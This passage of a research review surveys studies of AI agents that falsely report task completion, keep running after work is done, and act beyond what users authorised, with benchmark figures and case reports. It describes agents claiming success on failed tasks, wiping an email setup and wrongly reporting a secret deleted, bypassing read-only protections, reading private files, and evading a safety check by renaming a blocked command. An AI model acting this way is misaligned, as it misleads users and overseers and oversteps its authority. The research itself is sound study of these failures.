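Models also differed widely, with false claims making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but when it made false claims, its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. So the benefit of reasoning in VIGIL does not hold for every model and task.

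Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps and then record either success or failure in a database. This status is separate from anything the agent says, so Advani's result does not depend on interpreting the agent's wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. In the typical false success, the agent had read data several times without changing anything. Advani tested older models such as GPT-4o and included only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure, so this percentage shouldn't be taken as a general rate.

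Having another model judge the transcript doesn't solve the problem. Advani measured judges by *AUROC*, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. None of five judge models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

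Newer models make fewer false claims of completion in some cases, but they still make them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, found that agents reported completion without mentioning any shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed. The rate was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. Agents made the same kind of report in 73% of the steps they passed, so such a report is only weak evidence that a step succeeded.

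These agents usually checked their work and stopped when the available tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. Tests that an agent writes are based on its own reading of the request, so they will confirm a misreading. In *FeatureArc* (2026), another coding benchmark, stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing met the hidden tests not much more often than stages that ended with those tests failing (52.7% compared with 45.2%).

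Sometimes an agent does sound work but overlooks part of the request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update drew from a different copy of the repository. The tests were evidence that the code worked, but they didn't check whether it was in the right place.

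### Looking for completion inside the model

A model may give a false report because it has not registered the true state, or because the information is present inside the model but has too little influence on the answer. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these possibilities in *decision models*, small models that choose among fixed options such as "continue" and "complete" on an agent's behalf. A decision model reads the goal, a log of the agent's actions and the latest observation. In one example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi, and the log records that this succeeded, but the screen shows that Wi-Fi is off. The model gave a 65% probability to declaring the task done.

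The experiment used 1,235 decision points from phone apps, a text-based household game and a simulated shop. For each one, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote matched versions that differed only in the log or only in the observation. When a step had failed but was logged as successful, the models stopped, moved on or bought the item in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting. For all four models in all three settings, some part of the log affected the decision more, on average, than the observation did.

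Logs of this kind can easily be wrong. When another language model wrote the log from descriptions of the phone screen before and after a failed step, it reported success 39% of the time, even though it was told to be critical. In these cases, three decision models declared the task complete 77% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 48% when given an accurate log.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict from the activations in one layer whether the step had worked. On phone screens where the log always records success, failure is visible only on the screen. In these cases, the models' own outputs had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61, close to guessing, while the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.79. The probes had perfect scores in the game and the shop, but so did a classifier that read only the input text, because failures there come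 with phrases such as "Nothing happens." Across all the phone cases, the text classifier scored only 0.59, compared with at least 0.77 for the probes. The phone results are therefore the better evidence that a model can carry information about failure that its answer does not reflect.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then copied activations between matched cases, one layer at a time, to see where each input affected the decision. The observation influenced the decision by the middle of the network, but the log dominated in the last layers. They therefore read the probe in a middle layer and blocked a decision to stop if the probe indicated that the last step had failed. In trials with deliberately added failures, this veto raised task success by 18.7 percentage points in the household game, 5.0 in the shop and 5.1 in a phone simulator. In the shop and the simulator, it also beat random vetoes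 at the same rate, so the probe's signal was helping there. The probe needs examples from the agent it will monitor, and one trained on artificial cases did not transfer reliably.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could probe only models that have at most 12 billion parameters and decide without reasoning first. A larger agent that reasons at length may use its observations better. A probe also shows only that information is available, not that the model knows the task is unfinished.

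Aghzal (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that an agent's activations can represent the value of a better action even while the agent chooses a worse one. In one example, an agent on a grid kept repeating a poor move even though its observations favoured another. The study concerns how agents choose their next action, not whether they recognize completion, but an agent that keeps acting after finishing a task could have the same kind of fault.

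*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) may help explain why the log matters so much. It studied models writing code in several steps and found that they repeatedly worked out the current sub-goal from the task description, worked out their progress from the text so far, and compared the two, rather than carrying a sub-goal forward until it was done. If agents judge completion in a similar way, they would count a false line in the log as progress.

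### How a required report can change the result

In all of these experiments, success at a task was a poor guide to the accuracy of the agent's report. In one τ²-bench run, for example, GPT-5.5 completed its task even though it named the wrong stage in both of its reports along the way. Agents also did better in all of the experiments when something outside the model could expose a mistake, although neither the telecom results nor the comparison of ending rules isolates that effect.

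Requiring a report also tests whether the model follows the format. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 94.4% on W when it only had to observe whether an object was open or closed, or on or off. Its B score was zero because it always reported "success" or "fail" instead of naming the state. GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage of τ²-bench until Wang and colleagues removed the extra formatting it had put around its replies. As measures of recognition, these zeros would badly underestimate both models.

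Requiring a report can also change what an agent does. Wang and colleagues ran the StageIF checkpoints with and without the instruction to report. The instruction had no consistent effect on the quality of the replies, but it made two of the nine models less likely to speak to the user at the intermediate checkpoints, by 15.8 and 10.3 percentage points, and more likely to call a tool instead. Six models showed no clear change. In VIGIL, removing two lines that warned against premature claims of success changed B by at most 4.8 points in 20 open-weight models, so the exact wording mattered little. But every episode still required a report, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may produce failures that a plain stop action would not. A direct test would run the same models on the same episodes, both with a required report and with a plain stop action.

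Another experiment shows that the ways an agent can end a run can affect when it stops. In *Knowing When To Stop* (2026), Tianyu Chen, Xinran Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents repair tasks that the agents could not finish, for instance because the files were read-only. In nearly every run, the agent found enough evidence that only a person could remove the obstacle, yet about a third of runs continued until the budget ran out. The agents already had a tool for ending the run and could mark the work as unverified. When the researchers added a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, most of these overlong runs disappeared, though the effect varied and one model hardly ever used the new tool. The agents had the same evidence with and without this tool, so a lack of information alone does not explain why they failed to stop.

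## What happens when agents in use keep running after the work is done?

In those experiments, the researchers defined in advance what counted as a finished task, and most runs had a fixed limit. People who use agents for real work often have neither safeguard. Evidence about their agents comes mainly from recorded runs, published code and accounts of particular failures.

### Counts from recorded runs

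In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a list of 14 kinds of failure they had drawn up, known as MAST, to label 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Most of the runs used GPT-4-series models or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models. Of the failures they labelled, 15.7% were repeated steps, 12.4% were failing to recognize when to stop, and 6.2% were stopping too early.

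These percentages are shares of failures, not runs. If each run had two different failures on average, 12.4% of failures would mean that about 25% of runs had this one. If there were half as many failures as runs, about 6% of runs would have had it.

Being unaware of when to terminate also isn't quite the same as an overrun, because it can include failing to give up on a task that can't be completed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent standing in for the user keeps replying "Continue" although the problem cannot be solved.

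Whether agents stop too late or too early seems to depend heavily on the framework. Cemri and colleagues ran the same Qwen model 100 times in each of two frameworks that organise agents like the staff of a software company. In ChatDev, they recorded unawareness of termination 94 times and premature termination once. In MetaGPT, the counts were 3 and 47. An average over seven frameworks is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. The two frameworks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature is responsible.

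Repeated steps are an even weaker sign of an overrun. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, at least 59% of successful runs and at least 59% of failed ones contained repeated steps. The paper suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. Anthropic's developers saw research agents keep working after they had enough results, according to Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's own account. To catch this, they recommend watching agents work step by step, and counting repeated actions can't replace that.

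### Why termination misses are hard to count

*Diagnosing with Insights* calls activity after an agent's final answer a "termination miss", but its dataset doesn't show how often these misses occur in practice. The researchers built its 303 runs by inserting failures of ten types, in roughly equal numbers, into successful runs, so the share of termination misses reflects their design. They also required each inserted failure to make the whole task fail. This excludes harmless overruns, such as an unnecessary second check of a calendar, which may well be the most common kind.

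Results on the same dataset are a reason to be careful with automatic counts. Researchers often use a language model to label failures, as Cemri and colleagues did. When GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were given the 303 runs and a description of the ten types, they named the right type only 18% to 21% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. A method that first turned each log into a graph of steps, then checked for each type separately, was right 42% to 46% of the time. The models had to identify the failure that decided the outcome, which is harder than detecting whether a certain kind of failure occurred, so the MAST labels may be more accurate than these figures suggest.

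### Loops with nothing to end them

A fault in the harness can keep some agents running, whatever model they use. Hou and colleagues looked for such faults in 6,549 Python projects built on eight agent frameworks. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls or other costly actions with no effective limit.

The IAL-Scan tool analyses code without running it. It lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in each project, including those that a framework adds implicitly. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer can create a loop by linking the tool step back to the model step, without writing an explicit loop in the code. IAL-Scan then connects these elements in a graph and searches for cycles, which are sets of steps that can lead back to their starting point. It discards ordinary cycles, such as one that fetches a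 list page by page, and checks whether a limit covers each of the others.

A program can run indefinitely even if one part of it has a limit. Suppose a writing agent may take at most ten turns, and a second model reviews the result and sends it back until it is good enough. Each round is limited to ten turns, but the number of rounds is unlimited, so the total number of turns is too.

IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that looked safe, leaving 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool had failed to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

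The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, or about one in 140. The true share is probably somewhat higher. Hou and colleagues also searched the 264 projects with a coding agent and a plain language model, and a review of the extra alerts found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. They did not repeat this search in the remaining 6,285 projects. The filtering step also varies between runs, and in two repeats GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults.

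Three patterns account for 47 of the 68 faults. In 17 cases, the program retries after an error with no limit on attempts. In 16, it keeps running as long as the model makes tool calls, and in 14, agents can message each other indefinitely.

Many of these loops would repeat before the task is complete, not after. LiteRAG prompts a model for a plan and prompts it again whenever the program can't read the reply or rejects the plan, so it could loop forever without getting a plan. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA comes closer to running after the work is done. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. A model that returned nothing because it had nothing left to do would therefore be prompted to do more.

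The 0.7% also isn't a rate of overruns, because a loop without a limit does no harm if the model always stops promptly, and a loop with a limit of 500 steps can still overrun by hundreds of them. The scan deliberately left out agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. It does show that some published agents depend entirely on the model, a tool or another agent to end the loop. A hostile user could exploit this by sending a request or document designed to keep the loop going.

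### What a runaway loop could cost

Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 faults could run up large charges for model calls, but did not measure actual bills. The cost can grow much faster than the number of calls, because many harnesses send the model the whole history with each call. In 19 of the faults, the history or other stored state grows with every pass.

Suppose the first call contains *p* tokens and each pass adds *k* more. After *N* calls, the model has read

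*Np* + *kN*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With *p* at 2,000 and *k* at 500, ten calls involve reading 42,500 tokens, while 100 calls involve reading about 2.7 million. Ten times as many calls therefore means about 63 times as much text. If the model can read a million tokens at once, the history fills that space after roughly 2,000 calls, by which point the model has read about a billion tokens. Providers may charge less for text that the model has read before, which would reduce the bill but not change the pattern.

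This is also why a few unnecessary steps use more tokens after a long run than after a short one. With the same numbers, the model reads 40,000 tokens over five unnecessary calls after the tenth, and 265,000 over five after the hundredth.

### Starting again after a correct stop

An agent can also repeat finished work even if each of its runs ends properly. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to messaging, stored memory and scheduled tasks. The agents had their own email accounts and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines.

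One owner told an agent to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent repeatedly answered emails it had already answered, because nobody had specified a termination condition. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. That rule is easy to check, but the agent may never reply to a message if the owner opens it first, or if the agent opens it and crashes before answering.

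OpenClaw makes this kind of mistake easy because by default it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the agent is supposed to send a short code and stop. A stop action ends only the current check-in, so at the next one the agent has to recognise again that the old emails need no reply. With 48 check-ins a day, it has to be very reliable. If it had an independent 2% chance of overlooking its earlier reply each time, it would have a 62% chance of answering the same email again within a day.

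New messages can restart an agent in the same way. During an argument about whether it had violated a researcher's privacy, an agent called Ash said many times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it. Ash could not mute the channel or stop the harness from passing on messages, so deciding to stop had little effect.

### Four attempts to create a loop

Shapira and colleagues also tried to trap agents in loops. In the first attempt, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep checking for recently modified files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, decided that the files were stable and stopped. That is a sensible stopping rule when a request doesn't specify how long to wait.

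The second request was designed never to reach a stable state. Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor the same file for signs that it was out of date. It created two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" The model then stopped, but both programs ran in infinite loops and would continue until somebody shut them down.

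Whether this was an overrun is debatable. The researcher had asked for monitoring, which has no natural end, so Ash could reasonably have taken the request as permanent. But Ash didn't ask how long the monitoring should last or set an end time. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and the difficulty of shutting the programs down later. It left the existing programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

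In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for messages from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. Ash had correctly diagnosed the problem but had not stepped in.

The fourth attempt produced the longest loop. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Since every reply had to include a question, there would always be another message to answer. The agents talked for about an hour, designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Most owners would be glad that they stopped without being told to.

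### What case reports can show about frequency

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, because they chose a method in which a single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Their participants were looking for weaknesses, and the agents ran without the security precautions that OpenClaw recommends. The same agents often did too little, rarely using the scheduling tools unprompted and repeatedly asking their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously.

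Public complaints are even harder to turn into a rate. Hou and colleagues cite several, including a 2024 report that letting CrewAI agents delegate work to one another led to an infinite loop. If ten people in a month complain about an agent that wouldn't stop, there could have been 20 cases, if half of those affected complain, or 10,000, if one in a thousand does. Even the right count would not give a rate without the total number of runs. People are also more likely to complain about expensive or embarrassing failures than about an agent that checks its work three times too often, which they may never notice.

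First impressions of an incident can be wrong, too. Shapira and colleagues designed their looping experiment after two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation. The owner panicked and took Flux down, but it later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

### Sorting the incidents by cause

Stopping promptly would have prevented few of the failures in the study that look like cases of an agent not knowing when to stop.

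| Incident | Cause | Would stopping sooner have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the same emails again | No reliable way to tell which emails were finished | Only if the agent also kept a record for its next run |
| Background programs that never end | The agent set no end time and did not clean up | No, because the programs ran without the model |
| An hour of messages between two agents | The instruction had no end | Yes |
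| A supposedly endless conversation | A person kept prompting the agents | No, because it was not a runaway loop |
| Wiping an email setup to delete one message | A drastic method that didn't achieve the goal | Only if the agent had stopped before the wipe |

In the last case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic solution, Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall Ash's email by hand.

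This was faulty execution followed by a false completion report, not an overrun, because the task was never complete. An extra step to check the mailbox might have helped. A budget limit wouldn't have made much difference, since a single action did the damage. Preventing the repeated email replies requires a record that persists from one run to the next, and the background programs need an expiry date.

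## How often do agents do more than the task asked for?

Unlike an overrun, scope overreach can happen at any point in a run. Ash, for example, wiped its email setup while the task was still incomplete. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent only to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete. The agent returns its list, but while preparing it, the agent also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails, though she loses nothing important.

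An agent can also finish the task and then add to it. In one run in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), a user asked the model Kimi K3 why it had written some code in a certain way and whether that would cause a fault. The model answered the questions, then wrote "Let me fix both files" and edited three files. Since it had already answered, recognizing completion better might not have prevented the edits.

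An agent can also overreach just by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as calling an airport when the task didn't include a call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help budget for a trip.

Agents overreached in about one in five runs on two large benchmarks, and in about one in ten on an earlier one. None of these figures measures how often agents overreach in everyday use, and they depend heavily on how the researchers decided what the user had authorised.

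### A benchmark of ordinary coding requests

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an action as overeager if the prompt does not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it either changes something or reads from a place on a list of sensitive locations, such as stored keys. They listed the overeager actions for each scenario in advance, and they count a run as overeager if the agent takes at least one of them.

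In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents in the study deleted that file.

Qu and colleagues designed 101 scenarios by hand, generated five variations of each and removed five duplicates, which left 500. Each scenario had to be possible to complete without overreach, and a scripted careless agent had to overstep more limits in it than a scripted cautious one. Software recorded the agent's commands and its use of built-in file tools during each run, and compared the files from before and after the run. Fixed rules then determined whether the agent had overreached.

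The benchmark covers about 7,500 runs across 15 combinations of product and model. The average overeager rate was 10.8%. Three models ran in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Claude model overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its tendency to ask before continuing, while the other three products ran with permissive settings.

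The true rates are probably a little lower than these. When two people reviewed 50 of the runs, they confirmed overreach in 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms came from one of the benchmark's 24 kinds of scenario.

### Removing the statement of scope

A prompt can include a block of text that states what the agent may and may not touch. Qu and colleagues suspected that this block changes what a benchmark measures, because the agent can follow a list instead of working out the limits for itself. To test this, they ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, which can also run other companies' models, using two versions of each prompt that were identical except that one left out the block.

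| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with scope stated | Overeager without |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For GLM-4.6, this is a rise from 0 to 13 of the 76 scenarios. The statement was the only change to the prompts, and all three models moved in the same direction, so it very likely affected their behavior in these scenarios.

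The size of the effect is much less certain. Another set of runs with MiniMax and no statement of scope gave a rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the main benchmark, which also varied the wording, the files and other details, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios with no statement of scope. The rate was 2.6 percentage points lower in scenarios that named what was out of bounds, a difference that could be chance. Qu and colleagues describe the 76 scenarios as a sensitive group and treat the larger effect as an upper bound.

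The smaller figure is also limited because it comes from comparing groups of different scenarios. Each group has fewer than 170 scenarios, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect of several points.

### Two benchmarks that found one in five

Some of the same researchers then built a second benchmark and ran it on four products and five models (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *SNARE*). Agents overreached in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. The rate ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. In one scenario, the user asks for a database migration, and the agent copies live passwords into a file when it could have referred to them indirectly.

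SNARE's design pushes the rate up. It gives more runs to the kinds of scenario that have already produced the most overreach, and it adds small pressures to the prompts or files. It also counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves behind any file the scenario did not call for, or removes one, even if the user would have been happy with the change. Qu and colleagues therefore call the result an elicitation rate and warn against reading it as a measure of how common overreach is.

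Across the 12 combinations of product and model that both benchmarks tested, the average rate was 22.07% in SNARE and 9.76% in the earlier benchmark. The rule about files is a more likely cause of this difference than the extra runs for productive scenarios, which probably explain little of it because the rate did not rise as the runs went on. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark but the highest in SNARE, and its rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1% to 42.8%. The setups differ in other ways too, but a reversal this large is a good reason not to rank products by a single benchmark.

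Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which a real agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned each case into an "authorization contract" that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions outside it. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks, in areas from software to healthcare. The test environment does not signal completion or end the run when the task is complete, so it can detect overreach both before and after completion. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overreach.

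Zhang and colleagues found that agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The lowest rate for any combination of harness, model and reasoning effort was 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. The overall rate is close to SNARE's 19.51% only by coincidence, since the tasks, models and scoring all differ. It may be high because every task was derived from a case in which an agent overreached. It may also be low because the judge counts only the actions listed in the contract.

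The benchmarks differ on whether the product or the model has more effect on overreach. In SNARE, the product accounts for 56% of the explained variation in rates and the model for 21%, with the rest due to particular pairings. Zhang and colleagues found that the three harnesses averaged between 18.1% and 19.7%, while the four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. They gave every harness the same task tools and a user to consult, which may have removed some of the product differences that affect rates in SNARE.

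Overreach was also about as common in completed runs (19.1%) as in the others (about a fifth). In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps. Asking the models to reason more barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Zhang and colleagues compared matched tasks to see what leads agents to overreach. The rate of overreach was 17.9% when the unauthorised action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, which is not a clear difference. Ordinary pressures led to overreach more often (23.5%) than text planted by an attacker (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority.

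### Do more realistic tests give lower rates?

Models can sometimes detect that a scenario is artificial, and may then behave better. Lim and Neo tried to avoid this by starting from 100 real coding sessions on public projects. They cut each session off partway through. From there, a language model called the auditor wrote the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, while the model under test wrote the agent's side. Judges scored only what happened after the cut.

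When a judge compared these transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original, uncut sessions 43% of the time, and audits invented from scratch only 29% of the time. Lim and Neo ran three situations on three models, 900 audits in total.

| Situation | What counted as overreach | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
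| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Creating, editing or deleting a file | 6–31% |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87–94% |

Rates in realistic settings are therefore not consistently lower or higher than in the benchmarks. The rate depends far more on the situation than on the model. Most of the overreach was mild. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score.

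The percentages also don't estimate how often agents overreach in real sessions, because the auditor steered each test session toward a particular opportunity to overreach. Sometimes it didn't steer strongly enough, and the agent never came across the colleague's login.

The read-only file is ambiguous because the agent could take the error for a fault that needs fixing. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the setting that locked the file, cleared it and carried on without telling the user. Lim and Neo repeated this situation with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits. In one of those, Kimi acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it."

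Together with the paired prompts, this is fairly strong evidence that agents follow a specific written limit better than they infer one. Such a limit is easy to write, but a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not remember that the old passwords are in it.

### General rules and narrower tools

Broad advice seems to help much less than a specific prohibition. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on about 7,400 small tasks, such as completing one function or deleting one file. The tasks were narrow enough that they could identify unauthorised changes by comparing what the agent changed with what the task required. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 created files that nobody had requested in 79% of cases when the task was only to run or test a function, but in fewer than 5% when the task was to write code.

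Do and colleagues then tried several remedies on two agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average rate over 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Remedy | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77% | 18.19% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 13.02% | 17.04% |
| Five special-purpose tools | 10.54% | 15.79% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.11% | 12.31% |

The written rules give general advice, such as to inspect the relevant files and surrounding code first. The special tools are narrower than ordinary ones. For example, one can change only the body of a single function, so the agent can't accidentally alter the rest of the file. CODE-KIT combines rules and tools, and uses another language model to pick the few that suit each task. Do and colleagues found that agents with all five tools sometimes chose the wrong one.

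These averages include syntax errors, unread files and failed tasks, so they can't be compared with the one-in-five rates. Some of the individual measures are closer to overreach. With CODE-KIT, the share of smolagents runs that created unrequested files fell from 6.67% to 0.33%, and the share that changed unrelated files fell from 5.33% to 1.67%. Unnecessary changes to the computer's setup rose slightly, from 6.50% to 7.39%. The improvement was smaller in OpenHands, partly because the agent could still use its ordinary file editor and command line instead of the special tools.

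### What developers measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a system card (a developer's report on how it tested a new model), describes a new test of whether a model stays within scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent has more reason to exceed its scope when it can't succeed by permitted means. In Zhang and colleagues' three harnesses, where agents completed nearly all the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate was lower, between 13.5% and 18.9%.

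GPT-6 Astra may still overreach despite its rate of zero on this test. The UK AI Security Institute cautioned, according to the news site Transformer, that the model often considers whether its surroundings are simulated, so it might act differently in real ones. OpenAI has a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs that it is going outside the user's instructions, but warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in realistic browsing and office settings, the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take excessive access.

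In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's study of the model's internals indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, teaching a model where the limits are will not be enough to prevent such actions. Lim and Neo cite an example from the same card, in which a safety check blocked the command "git" and the model evaded the check by giving the command another name.

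These tests focus on serious or destructive actions. A model could do well on all of them and still edit files when the user only asked a question.

### Drifting past a numerical target

The limit in a request can also be a quantity. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a number near a target for 100 steps while random changes raised or lowered it. At each step, the model chose how much to add and received a score, which fell if the number was too high or too low. Both models largely succeeded when they had one number to control.

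When they had two numbers to control, both models often did well for a while and then drove one far above its target while neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to one number at step 31, then 20, then 25. By step 99, it was adding 325 units at a time, and that number was 10,984 above its target.

The argument about maximisers that never stop does not explain this run well, because a model that maximised the score it was given would have stopped adding. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including that models fall back on maximising by default and that they start to copy their own recent actions. The steady increases of five look more like copying.

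In a related task, the models divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave nearly everything to one goal from step 11 onward, and that goal ended with 1,076 units while the other had 154. An explicit hint about balancing the two improved results considerably but did not prevent every failure. Because the experiments used ten runs per model and task, and both models are now old, the results show that this drift can happen but not how common it is in current agents.

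### Initiative and needless questions

Users welcome some extra actions. A programmer who asks "why is this slow?" may well be pleased to find it fixed. In one of the audits, Kimi K3's reasoning before it edited the file included the line "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution." Lim and Neo count that edit as overreach, but some users would welcome it. An agent that asks about everything is also tiresome, as the owners in the OpenClaw study found when their agents kept requesting detailed instructions.

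Asking the user seems to reduce overreach. Zhang and colleagues' agents could consult a simulated user, and they did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest, and a clear difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so the runs may have differed in other ways. If asking caused the whole difference, it would prevent one case of overreach for every 13 runs in which the agent asked. The simulated user always replied and refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a real person who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

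Agents that ask more questions don't necessarily finish less work. In the first benchmark by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, while the products that asked less completed 69.9% to 73.5%, although the OpenHands figures leave out a few runs that timed out. Completion rates don't show how much of the user's time the questions took, and Zhang and colleagues call for studies of when people want to be asked.

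A sensible assistant would be more careful when more is at stake, asking before it deletes the only copy of a file but not before it fixes a typo. Agents showed little sign of this so far in the matched tasks, where they overreached almost as often when the action would do direct harm as when it wouldn't.

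## Can stopping at the right point be trained?

Written rules and narrower tools restrain an agent without training it. Several research groups have tried to train agents to decide when to stop, with some success. Almost all of their results concern agents that gather information, such as a model that decides when a patient has answered enough questions for a diagnosis. There is much less evidence that training can teach an agent to stop once it has finished a task such as moving a meeting or repairing a program.

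### Pairs that differ in one answer

CaRT, a method by Liu, Qu and colleagues, trains a model to choose between "continue" and "terminate" at each step. In the medical version, one model plays a doctor and questions a simulated patient. After each answer, the trained model reads the conversation and decides whether it contains enough information for a diagnosis. When it chooses to stop, another model makes the diagnosis.

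To build the training examples, Liu and colleagues first looked for the point at which a conversation contained enough information for a diagnosis. They cut each conversation off after every answer and had the diagnostic model attempt a diagnosis 50 times from the text up to that point. They kept the conversations in which a single question and answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

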